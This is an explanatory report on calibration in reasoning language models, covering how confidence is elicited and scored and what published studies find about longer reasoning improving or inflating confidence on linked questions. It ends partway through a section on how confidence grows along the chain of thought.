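# Reasoning budgets and calibration: whether a language model's confidence holds up when related questions get different amounts of thinking

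## Confidence, calibration and reasoning budgets

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It produces this chain one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The reasoning budget is the amount of computation that a user or provider allows for one question, and researchers usually count it in tokens. A model can also give a confidence with its answer, which is the probability that the answer is right or that an event will happen. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match what turns out to be true. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

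Suppose a hospital's finance director asks an AI system how likely a health bill is to become law this year, and it answers 60% a second later. She then asks how likely a court is to block the law if it passes. The system spends ten minutes going through precedents and likely plaintiffs, and answers 30%. She multiplies the two and plans for an 18% chance that the bill passes and is then blocked. The 60% is a quick estimate, meaning the probability a model gives after little reasoning, and the 30% is a slow estimate, given after much more. Multiplying them is sound only if each is accurate at the reasoning budget that produced it and both rest on the same beliefs about the world. Here they might not, because the ten minutes of reasoning about the lawsuit may have turned up reasons to doubt that the bill will pass, which the 60% doesn't take into account.

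### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Researchers call the answer verbalized confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models work through a question, reason about how sure they were, and then pick one of ten bands from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Several of the reasoning models tended to skip reasoning about their confidence, so the researchers forced them to do it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a number between 0 and 1 for every option of a multiple-choice question. Asking for confidence requires only one response and works even with models whose internals are private. But a stated 90% is generated text, and it may not match any probability inside the model.

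A model can also state its confidence before it answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models towards self-consistency, describes a version in which the model predicts its success rate on a question and researchers compare this prediction with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts.

Researchers can also measure confidence using token probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the answer as written. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 gets about 0.84. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, used the logarithm of this product on 30 problems from the mathematics competition AIME. Longer answers tend to get lower products, so researchers often correct for length,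 but every AIME answer is a three-digit number. The probability of an answer also depends on the reasoning before it. If a chain of thought has just concluded "204", the model will give 204 a probability close to 1, whether or not it is correct.

Sampling estimates confidence without access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. The idea is that a confident model should give stable answers (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025), though a model can repeat a mistake just as stably. Ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one, but with only four, the confidence in the leading answer can only be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

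Some measures combine these methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the token method to the confidence statement itself. The model begins a decimal with "0.", and the researchers average the ten digits that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. The paper's sampling method groups matching answers and averages the confidence stated within the largest group, so its "self-consistency" is not a plain count. CalibSFT, the training method under study, improved confidence under both of these measures and the verbalized one, which suggests that the measures draw partly on the same information.

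Researchers have not settled which method of obtaining a model's confidence gives the best numbers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites three inconsistent findings: Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues found token confidence better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper's own experiments show that which method does best can depend on how one measures, even on identical answers. Findings about reasoning length and confidence should therefore be reported with the type of confidence used.

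### Scoring ten answers

The table gives ten answers from an imaginary model, six of them right. For scoring, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Answer | Confidence | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 70% | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
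| 8 | 70% | wrong | 0.49 |
| 9 | 40% | right | 0.36 |
| 10 | 40% | wrong | 0.16 |

The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus average accuracy, here 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%, a gap of nine percentage points. In this measure, overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. The same models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions.

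Expected calibration error (ECE) keeps such errors apart. One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The 90% bin has an accuracy of 75%, and the 70% and 40% bins each have an accuracy of 50%. So the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. This result depends on the choice of bins. If the 70% and 40% answers share a bin, overconfidence in the 70% answers offsets underconfidence in the 40% answers, and the ECE drops to 0.12 even though the answers are the same. Small samples also distort the ECE. Four answers can't be exactly 90% right, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error here.

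The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and result, and lower is better. The last column sums to 2.52, which gives a Brier score of 0.252. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it actually holds. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

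AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 of them, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5. The AUROC is therefore (11 + 4) ÷ 24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

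Now keep the ten answers and change only the confidences.

| Confidences | ECE | Overconfidence gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.252 | 0.625 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 95% on each right answer, 85% on each wrong one | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 1 |

A model that gives 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the last row ranks every right answer above every wrong one but is poorly calibrated, since the answers it gives 85% are all wrong.

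The Brier score reflects both faults, so the middle row scores better than the first, even though the first is more informative. The score has three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating answers more likely to be correct from those less likely to be, plus a term fixed by the overall accuracy. For the first table, that is 0.027 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.252. A study that reports only the total therefore doesn't show whether longer reasoning corrected the level of confidence or improved its ordering.

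Real models also show this mismatch. On mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, Yoon and colleagues found that GLM-4-0414, a model without extended reasoning, had a better AUROC than its reasoning counterpart (0.681 against 0.633) but a worse Brier score (0.256 against 0.216). They attributed such AUROC advantages to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% confidence when its own answer was among the options, and 85% when it had to pick the closest one. Both figures were too high, but the difference between them was enough to separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well.

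Which property matters depends on how the confidence is used. Jurayj and colleagues considered systems that may decline to answer, with one point for a right answer and a penalty for a wrong one. If the penalty is one point, answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. If the penalty is twenty points, the chance has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%. A good AUROC helps such a system choose which questions to decline first, but the 95% threshold is useful only if answers given with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

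### Ways of varying a budget

Researchers and users change the amount of reasoning in at least six ways.

- A token cap ends the chain of thought at a set length, and the model then answers with what it has.
- An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, changes how long a model tends to reason without fixing a number.
- Budget forcing works in both directions. Jurayj and colleagues ignored a model's attempts to stop early and added the word "Wait", then closed the reasoning once it reached the budget. They did this at every budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100.
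- Cutting a finished chain short means letting the model reason to its natural end, then going back and asking for an answer at earlier points. Yoon and colleagues did so after every token on one trivia question; the answer, "Cleisthenes", stayed the same throughout while the confidence rose and fell.
- Comparing chains of different natural length needs no intervention, but hard questions tend to draw long chains, so length and difficulty are easy to confuse.
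- Drawing more samples spends the extra computation on separate attempts, usually with a vote at the end, and no single chain gets longer.

Today's leading commercial models mostly offer the effort setting. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max, and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Reasoning is always on in that model, as it was in Fable 5.1. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* says that Fable 5.1 rejects requests for a fixed number of thinking tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting "none". Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list four levels and say that requests that set a token budget return an error. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports the same error for Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. Gemini 4 Carbon,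 which reasons for longer, also takes a thinking level. Alibaba's Qwen models are the exception. Qwen's *Thinking* describes a cap on reasoning, after which the model answers immediately, and a switch that turns reasoning off in its hybrid models.

A limit on total output cannot replace a cap on reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the output limit as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how much reasoning the model allocates, so a response that reaches it midway can come back empty, with no answer or confidence. OpenAI gives the same warning. Budget forcing and cutting reasoning chains short require control over the reasoning text, which OpenAI does not return and Google returns only in summary. Researchers therefore run those experiments on models with downloadable weights. Jurayj and colleagues used R1-32B and s1-32B, two 32-billion-parameter models that are far weaker than the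 current leaders, so applying their results to Claude or GPT-6.2 is an extrapolation. Repeated sampling is possible with any model, since it only requires sending a question more than once, though Firerun notes that Hydrogen ignores temperature, the usual control over how much the samples vary.

Two connected questions sent at the same effort setting can get very different reasoning budgets without anyone choosing it. At a given setting, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and Google describes similar behaviour in Gemini. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking in different models, as Anthropic warns is the case for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Defaults differ too. Hydrogen's is high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's was medium, so an app that never set a level got more reasoning after switching from Flash to Hydrogen, with no error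 message.

### Linked questions and coherence

Linked questions are questions whose answers logically constrain each other. Questions about the hospital director's bill form a small linked set. Let P be the statement that the bill becomes law this year, and not-P that it does not. Let Q be the statement that a court blocks it before the end of next year. Q given P is the chance that a court blocks the bill in that period if it becomes law this year, and P-and-Q is the chance that both happen. Q can happen without P, because the bill could become law next January and be blocked later that year.

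Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to four possible outcomes: 18% that the bill passes this year and a court blocks it, 42% that it passes and no court blocks it, 2% that it doesn't pass this year but a court still blocks it in time, and 38% that neither happens. Every other probability follows by addition or division. Writing Pr for probability, P for the bill passing this year and Q for a court blocking it, we get Pr(P) = 0.60, Pr(not-P) = 0.40, Pr(Q) = 0.20, Pr(P-and-Q) = 0.18 and Pr(Q given P) = 0.18 ÷ 0.60 = 0.30. A set of probabilities is coherent if they could all come from one distribution of this kind.

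| Probabilities | Rule | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P; not-P | they sum to 1 | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1 |
| P; P-and-Q | Pr(P-and-Q) is at most Pr(P) | 0.18 ≤ 0.60 |
| Q; P-and-Q | Pr(P-and-Q) is at most Pr(Q) | 0.18 ≤ 0.20 |
| Q given P; P-and-Q | Pr(P-and-Q) is at most Pr(Q given P) | 0.18 ≤ 0.30 |
| not-P; P-and-Q | they sum to at most 1 | 0.40 + 0.18 ≤ 1 |
| P; Q given P; P-and-Q | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) = Pr(P-and-Q) | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 |
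| P; Q given P; Q | Pr(Q) lies between Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) and that product plus Pr(not-P) | 0.18 ≤ 0.20 ≤ 0.58 |

The probabilities in the other five pairs, such as P with Q or P with Q given P, do not constrain each other except at the extremes of 0 and 1, and a rule applies only when a third probability is added. Checking pairs is therefore not enough. A model that gives 60% for P, 30% for Q given P and 28% for P-and-Q passes every two-way test but breaks the product rule, which requires 18% for P-and-Q. Anyone who accepts bets at incoherent odds can be made to lose money whatever happens, and the other side's guaranteed gain, called the arbitrage profit, can measure the incoherence.

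Probabilities can be coherent without matching the world. A forecaster who gives every bill a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing is coherent on each one, but if only half of them pass, she is badly overconfident. We can check her coherence as soon as she makes her forecasts, but we need the results of the votes to check her calibration. *Position* distinguishes calibration from the consistency checks earlier in the paper because it requires an outside source of truth that the model cannot supply.

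Calibration studies can also remove incoherence before they measure calibration. When a model's probabilities for the options of a question did not sum to 1, Michael and colleagues divided each by the total, which would turn 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. This adjustment is reasonable, but the calibration result then describes the adjusted 0.67, not the 0.8 that a user would have seen.

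Unequal reasoning budgets can produce answers that are calibrated but incoherent. Suppose 50 of 100 bills pass. Asked quickly whether each bill will pass, a model always says 50%, which is calibrated. Asked whether each will fail, with more time to reason, it gives 50 bills an 80% chance of failing, and 40 of them fail. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 of them fail. These answers are calibrated too, but the model's chances of passing and failing for each bill sum to either 130% or 70% instead of 100%.

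A calibration test on either set of answers alone would find no error. The quick figure also satisfies the martingale property, the rule that a current probability should equal the average of those one expects to hold later, since the slow chances of failure average 50%. The conflict appears when someone compares the two answers. Among the bills given a slow 80% chance of failure, only one in five passes, so the quick 50% chance of passing is far too high for them.

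## The view that longer reasoning makes confidence more accurate

When a quick answer and a slow answer conflict, an obvious response is to believe the slow one, and several groups of researchers have evidence that supports this. In their view, a model that answers immediately has only one candidate answer to judge, while a model that reasons first can come up with other candidates, test them, and use the results to decide how confident to be. It has good reason to be confident if the alternatives fail, but should lower its confidence if one of them holds up, even if it keeps the same answer.

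A trivia question from Yoon and colleagues, which asked a model which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, shows the process on a small scale. The model's confidence rose when it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it mentioned Pericles, rose again when it ruled him out, and peaked after one more check.

Michael and colleagues compare models with people, who become less overconfident when someone asks them why they might be wrong or what information they lack. *CALIBER* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating confidence both before and after reasoning, treats confidence beforehand as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. The later estimate can therefore draw on evidence that didn't exist when the model made the earlier one.

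### Reasoning models against their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which ask for facts, and the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are harder multiple-choice benchmarks. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The three exceptions they discuss all involve AUROC. Their full results include a fourth, in which R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094).

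The factual questions are the fairest test because reasoning does little for accuracy on them. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% of the answers right and its non-reasoning counterpart got 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the better AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Its better confidence scores therefore can't have come from answering more questions correctly. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence bands for more than 80% of questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of bands. When R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence was above 60%, it almost matched the model's accuracy, though the model rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

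Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with its thinking mode on or off. On TriviaQA its ECE was 0.063 with thinking and 0.207 without. However, the main results list exactly the same figures for Qwen3 with thinking as for QwQ, a different model, on all six question sets. One row is probably a copying error, so the 0.063 may not belong to Qwen3. In separate runs in the appendix, Qwen3's ECE was also lower with thinking. When it expressed its confidence only in words, its ECE was 0.079 with thinking and 0.169 without. When it gave a number directly, the figures were 0.169 and 0.238.

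How a model expresses confidence matters a good deal. The table shows results on NonambigQA when models gave a number instead of choosing one of the ten bands. In each cell, the first figure is for the non-reasoning model and the second for the reasoning model.

| Pair | ECE, ten bands | ECE, number | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct; R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297; 0.195 | 0.374; 0.380 | 0.672; 0.770 |
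| GLM-4; GLM-Z1 | 0.246; 0.209 | 0.217; 0.306 | 0.702; 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5; EXAONE-Deep | 0.302; 0.288 | 0.357; 0.330 | 0.647; 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off; on | 0.403; 0.226 | 0.379; 0.380 | 0.659; 0.725 |

When models state their confidence as a bare number, the reasoning models lose their ECE advantage in three of the four pairs, and GLM-Z1 does clearly worse than GLM-4. The reasoning models keep their AUROC advantage in all four. Yoon and colleagues note that asking for a bare number hurts calibration in both kinds of model, and on TriviaQA the reasoning models kept their lead on every measure. Still, these results are stronger evidence that reasoning helps a model rank its answers than that it matches the model's level of confidence to its accuracy.

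### Which part of the reasoning helps

Reasoning and non-reasoning models are trained differently, so comparing them can't show that the reasoning itself improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues therefore cut finished chains of thought at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%, and measured calibration at each point. They used the factual questions, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the chain went on, and most of the trends were statistically significant. The non-reasoning models didn't show this pattern. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best with no chain of thought and worse with the full chain.

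So writing more text before answering isn't enough. To find out which parts of the reasoning help, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's chains, then gave the edited chains back to R1-Distill-Qwen. One version removed hedging words such as "maybe". Another removed non-linear reasoning (alternatives, revisions and backtracking) and kept only the steps that supported the final answer. These are the results on TriviaQA.

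| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging words | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without non-linear reasoning | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain of thought | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the non-linear reasoning nearly quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE), while accuracy stayed about the same. ECE was slightly worse with a chain that contained only supporting steps than with no chain. Removing the model's explicit thoughts about its confidence made much less difference. This fits the idea that a model's confidence becomes more accurate through work on the question, and that introspection adds little.

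One weakness of the experiment is that a chain stripped of every doubt is a one-sided argument, which would make any reader more confident. The result shows that the model's confidence responds to the alternatives written in its chain, but not that those alternatives were good tests of the answer. The drop in AUROC does suggest that they carried real information.

In another experiment, three non-reasoning models were given three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking before they answered. Their calibration improved on all three measures and on both factual sets. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, Qwen2.5's from 0.135 to 0.091 and EXAONE's from 0.118 to 0.096. In their published abstract, Yoon and colleagues describe this as "fully isolating" slow thinking as the source of the gains. That slightly overstates the result, because R1-Distill-Qwen's chains contain a lot of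 hedging, and the examples may have taught a more cautious tone along with a better method. But tone is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because AUROC also rose, and removing hedging words from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains had raised AUROC.

If calibration improves throughout a chain, making the chain longer should improve it further. Yoon and colleagues, whose work supports the view most directly, tested this prediction with budget forcing and found no reliable gain. They concluded that the quality of slow thinking matters more than its quantity, which is an important limit on the view. A model may stop because it has already tested the alternatives it can generate, so more tokens would only repeat the same checks.

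### Why exploring possible answers might help

*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) considers two possible sources of a model's stated confidence. The model might have an internal estimate of its uncertainty that it can report directly, or it might have no usable estimate until it generates several possible answers and compares how much they differ.

They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure that relies on sampling. The model answered each question ten times without reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, grouped answers with the same meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

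H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the groups. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and with natural logarithms a seven-to-three split gives 0.61. Higher entropy means lower confidence.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, the same model as Yoon and colleagues' R1-Distill-Qwen, on 270 open-ended questions. About half required mathematics, and nearly all the others required factual knowledge. To test stated confidence, they set the length of the reasoning by budget forcing. With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. This rose to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens and 0.88 at the longest budgets, about level with semantic entropy. The table compares the methods at similar amounts of compute.

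| Questions and method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts, stated confidence, 200-token budget | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts, semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence, 200-token budget | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

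On facts, 200 tokens of reasoning were enough to bring stated confidence close to semantic entropy. On mathematics it took about 3,500.

Podolak and Verma credit exploration for the more accurate confidence, partly because AUROC on factual questions kept improving with longer reasoning even though accuracy didn't, so the model wasn't just finding more right answers. They also note that semantic entropy works well with no chain of thought. As in long reasoning, the model spends tokens producing different possible answers.

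Podolak and Verma's third reason comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini used only DeepSeek's chain of thought to estimate how likely DeepSeek was to give each possible answer. The entropy of these estimates identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. They infer that the chain of thought contained nearly all the useful information about uncertainty, and that DeepSeek had no hidden estimate to report.

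The last step is open to doubt, as there is better evidence that exploration helps than that nothing else could. DeepSeek was instructed to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that" could have revealed a hidden estimate to the reader. The reader's list of options also always included the correct answer, so whenever DeepSeek was wrong, the list contained at least one alternative to its answer. This may have raised the entropy in just the cases the reader was meant to catch. The reader's scores also correlated only moderately with DeepSeek's (0.57), so the two did not measure exactly the same thing.

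Podolak and Verma also report better calibration, but they measured AUROC. Reasoning made the model's confidence much more informative about which answers were right, but the confidence was still far too high. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it averaged about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. The overall average was therefore about 89%, while only 63% of the answers were right, an overconfidence gap of roughly 26 percentage points.

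### Deciding when to answer

Jurayj and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model decide which questions to leave unanswered. They ran DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on 30 AIME problems and counted an answer only if the probability of its tokens exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. At a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. With a high threshold and a small budget, they answered few problems but got most of those right. With a larger budget, they answered more problems, but sometimes a smaller share of those answers were correct.

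Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers used a scheme with no penalty (Exam Odds) as well as the one-point (Jeopardy Odds) and twenty-point (High-Stakes Odds) penalties described earlier. For example, a model might answer five problems at a small budget, all correctly, and fifteen at a large budget, fourteen of them correctly.

| Budget | Right | Wrong | Exam | Jeopardy | High-Stakes |
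|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Large | 14 | 1 | 14 | 13 | −6 |

Under Exam Odds, there is no benefit to declining a question, so the best threshold is zero and a larger budget helps by producing more right answers. R1-32B and s1-32B looked about equally good on this scheme. Under Jeopardy Odds, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores, and R1-32B scored well above s1-32B at larger budgets. The two models' scores also differed under High-Stakes Odds at high thresholds. A larger budget can also lower the score under that scheme, as when the imaginary model's single mistake outweighs its nine extra right answers.

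R1-32B's advantage came from its confidence. Its average confidence in right answers rose with its reasoning budget, even though those answers now included some to harder problems that it had failed with less reasoning. The confidence of s1-32B didn't separate right from wrong answers as well. Longer reasoning can therefore make confidence more useful for deciding when to answer, but the benefit may differ between two models that gain the same accuracy. The study used 30 problems, so each one changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points, and it reports no direct measure of calibration.

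### Evidence from commercial models

Much of the evidence so far comes from one 32-billion-parameter model, which appears in all three studies. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial models, including GPT-5 at three effort settings. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts unavailable to a model, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across those runs.

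| GPT-5 effort | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.141 ± 0.016 | 74.9% | 0.078 ± 0.027 |
| Standard | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 76.6% | 0.067 ± 0.010 |
| High | 0.121 ± 0.010 | 75.8% | 0.076 ± 0.019 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that calibration broadly improves with effort. The step from low to standard supports this, although the gain of 0.024 is only one and a half times the spread between runs at low effort. The step from standard to high brings no gain, and the small difference between them is well within the noise. About a third of the improvement from low to standard follows from higher accuracy alone, through the term of the Brier score that accuracy fixes. Since ECE hardly moved, most of the rest probably came from better separation of right and wrong answers.

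Michael and colleagues found a much larger difference with LifeEval, a test in which a model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared this confidence with the true probability, calculated from US life tables. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for six chat models, and their confidence correlated much more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48). The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. But the chat models included older and smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers asked every model to think step by step, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better models.

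*Beyond Calibration* (2026) comes closer by comparing each model with itself, measuring the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a question. Confidence after solving was often better calibrated and better at ranking answers, and the change was smaller on trivia than on questions that need several steps. But on logic questions Claude got worse on both measures, with its ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. If testing alternatives explains the usual gain, Claude must have tested them poorly on these questions and become confident in conclusions it should have doubted.

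### What the view implies for linked questions

The view implies that when linked questions get different amounts of reasoning, the slower answer deserves more trust, but none of these studies tested that prediction. On this view, the hospital director should keep the 30% chance that a court blocks the law, but have the system reason longer about the 60% chance that the bill passes before she multiplies the two. If the system gives a quick 10% chance that the bill passes and a slow 18% chance that it passes and is then blocked, the two estimates can't both be right. On this view, she should raise the 10% to at least 18% and leave the slow estimate alone.

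The evidence supports this advice best when the quick answer involved almost no reasoning. It gives little reason to prefer an answer that took 8,000 tokens to one that took 2,000. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain from forcing models to reason longer, and GPT-5 did no better at high effort than at standard. *Don't Think Twice!* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) even found that larger budgets made calibration worse. The content of the reasoning should matter too. Ten minutes spent collecting arguments that a court will block the law would resemble the edited chains that left R1-Distill-Qwen overconfident, regardless of the number of tokens used.

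It is also uncertain how far results from trivia and mathematics apply to forecasts. A model can check an answer about Cleisthenes against facts it has learned, and it can check its algebra on an AIME problem. When it forecasts the vote on the bill, it can recall similar bills and consider ways this one might fail, but it cannot check the result because the vote hasn't happened yet.

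## The view that longer reasoning inflates confidence

A language model making a forecast can't check its conclusion against the world, so it has to judge the conclusion by arguments it wrote itself. Each token it generates depends on the tokens before it, which makes its answer and its confidence depend heavily on the chain of thought it has just produced. Several groups of researchers think this inflates confidence because the model treats a fluent, consistent argument as evidence for its conclusion, even if it would have argued just as fluently for a wrong one.

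Bayes' rule shows where the mistake lies:

odds of being right after the argument = odds before × (chance of writing this argument if right ÷ chance of writing it if wrong)

Suppose a model starts with a 60% chance that a health bill will pass (odds of 1.5 to 1), then writes two pages of reasons why it will. If it would have written equally good pages about a bill that was going to fail, the pages are not evidence and the chance should stay at 60%. If the model instead treats the pages as three times more likely to be written when a bill will pass than when it will fail, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1 and the chance to 82%. A longer chain of reasoning makes this worse, because each step looks like new evidence even though all the steps came from the same starting guess.

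### When the answer stays the same

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered every question once directly and once after thinking step by step, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the option it chose. The average probability was higher after reasoning in all seven models. Accuracy also rose, which would justify part of the increase, but the probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

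The researchers also separately analyzed the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Its accuracy on these questions is the same either way, so any change in expected calibration error (ECE) must come from its confidence. In each cell below, the first figure is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning.

| Model | ECE, all questions | ECE, same option both times |
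|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11; 0.28 | 0.06; 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11; 0.29 | 0.06; 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31; 0.38 | 0.22; 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23; 0.24 | 0.17; 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22; 0.30 | 0.14; 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21; 0.18 | 0.12; 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13; 0.11 | 0.07; 0.09 |

When the option stayed the same, reasoning made calibration worse in every model, though only slightly in OpenAI's two. Across all questions, those two were better calibrated after reasoning, probably because it corrected enough of their answers to outweigh the extra confidence.

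In one question, the model had to identify which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), but it then correctly chose bradycardia. The model assigned this answer a probability about ten percentage points higher than it did without reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't support it. Fu and colleagues compare this with how people become more confident in an answer when they explain it.

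None of the seven models is a reasoning model in the current sense, and the worked example in the prompt reached its answer without considering alternatives. Their chains of thought may therefore have resembled the one-sided ones that left R1-Distill-Qwen overconfident when Yoon and colleagues removed expressions of doubt from its reasoning.

### How confidence grows along the chain

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tracked the increase in confidence token by token in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. As Qwen3-VL-8B worked through visual mathematics problems from the MathVista benchmark, they measured the probability the model assigned to its eventual answer. This probability grew at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

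Some growth is expected, because the researchers tracked the final answer, and a chain of reasoning usually makes the answer it ends in more probable along the way. It is more worrying that the probability of right and wrong answers grew at equal rates. If the reasoning were a good test of the answer, the probability of right answers should usually grow faster.

The researchers then tested whether the model's mentions of its answer were responsible. Using OK-VQA, whose questions about images require outside knowledge, they masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning chain. They scored how well the answer's probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ordering and 1 is a perfect one.

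| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
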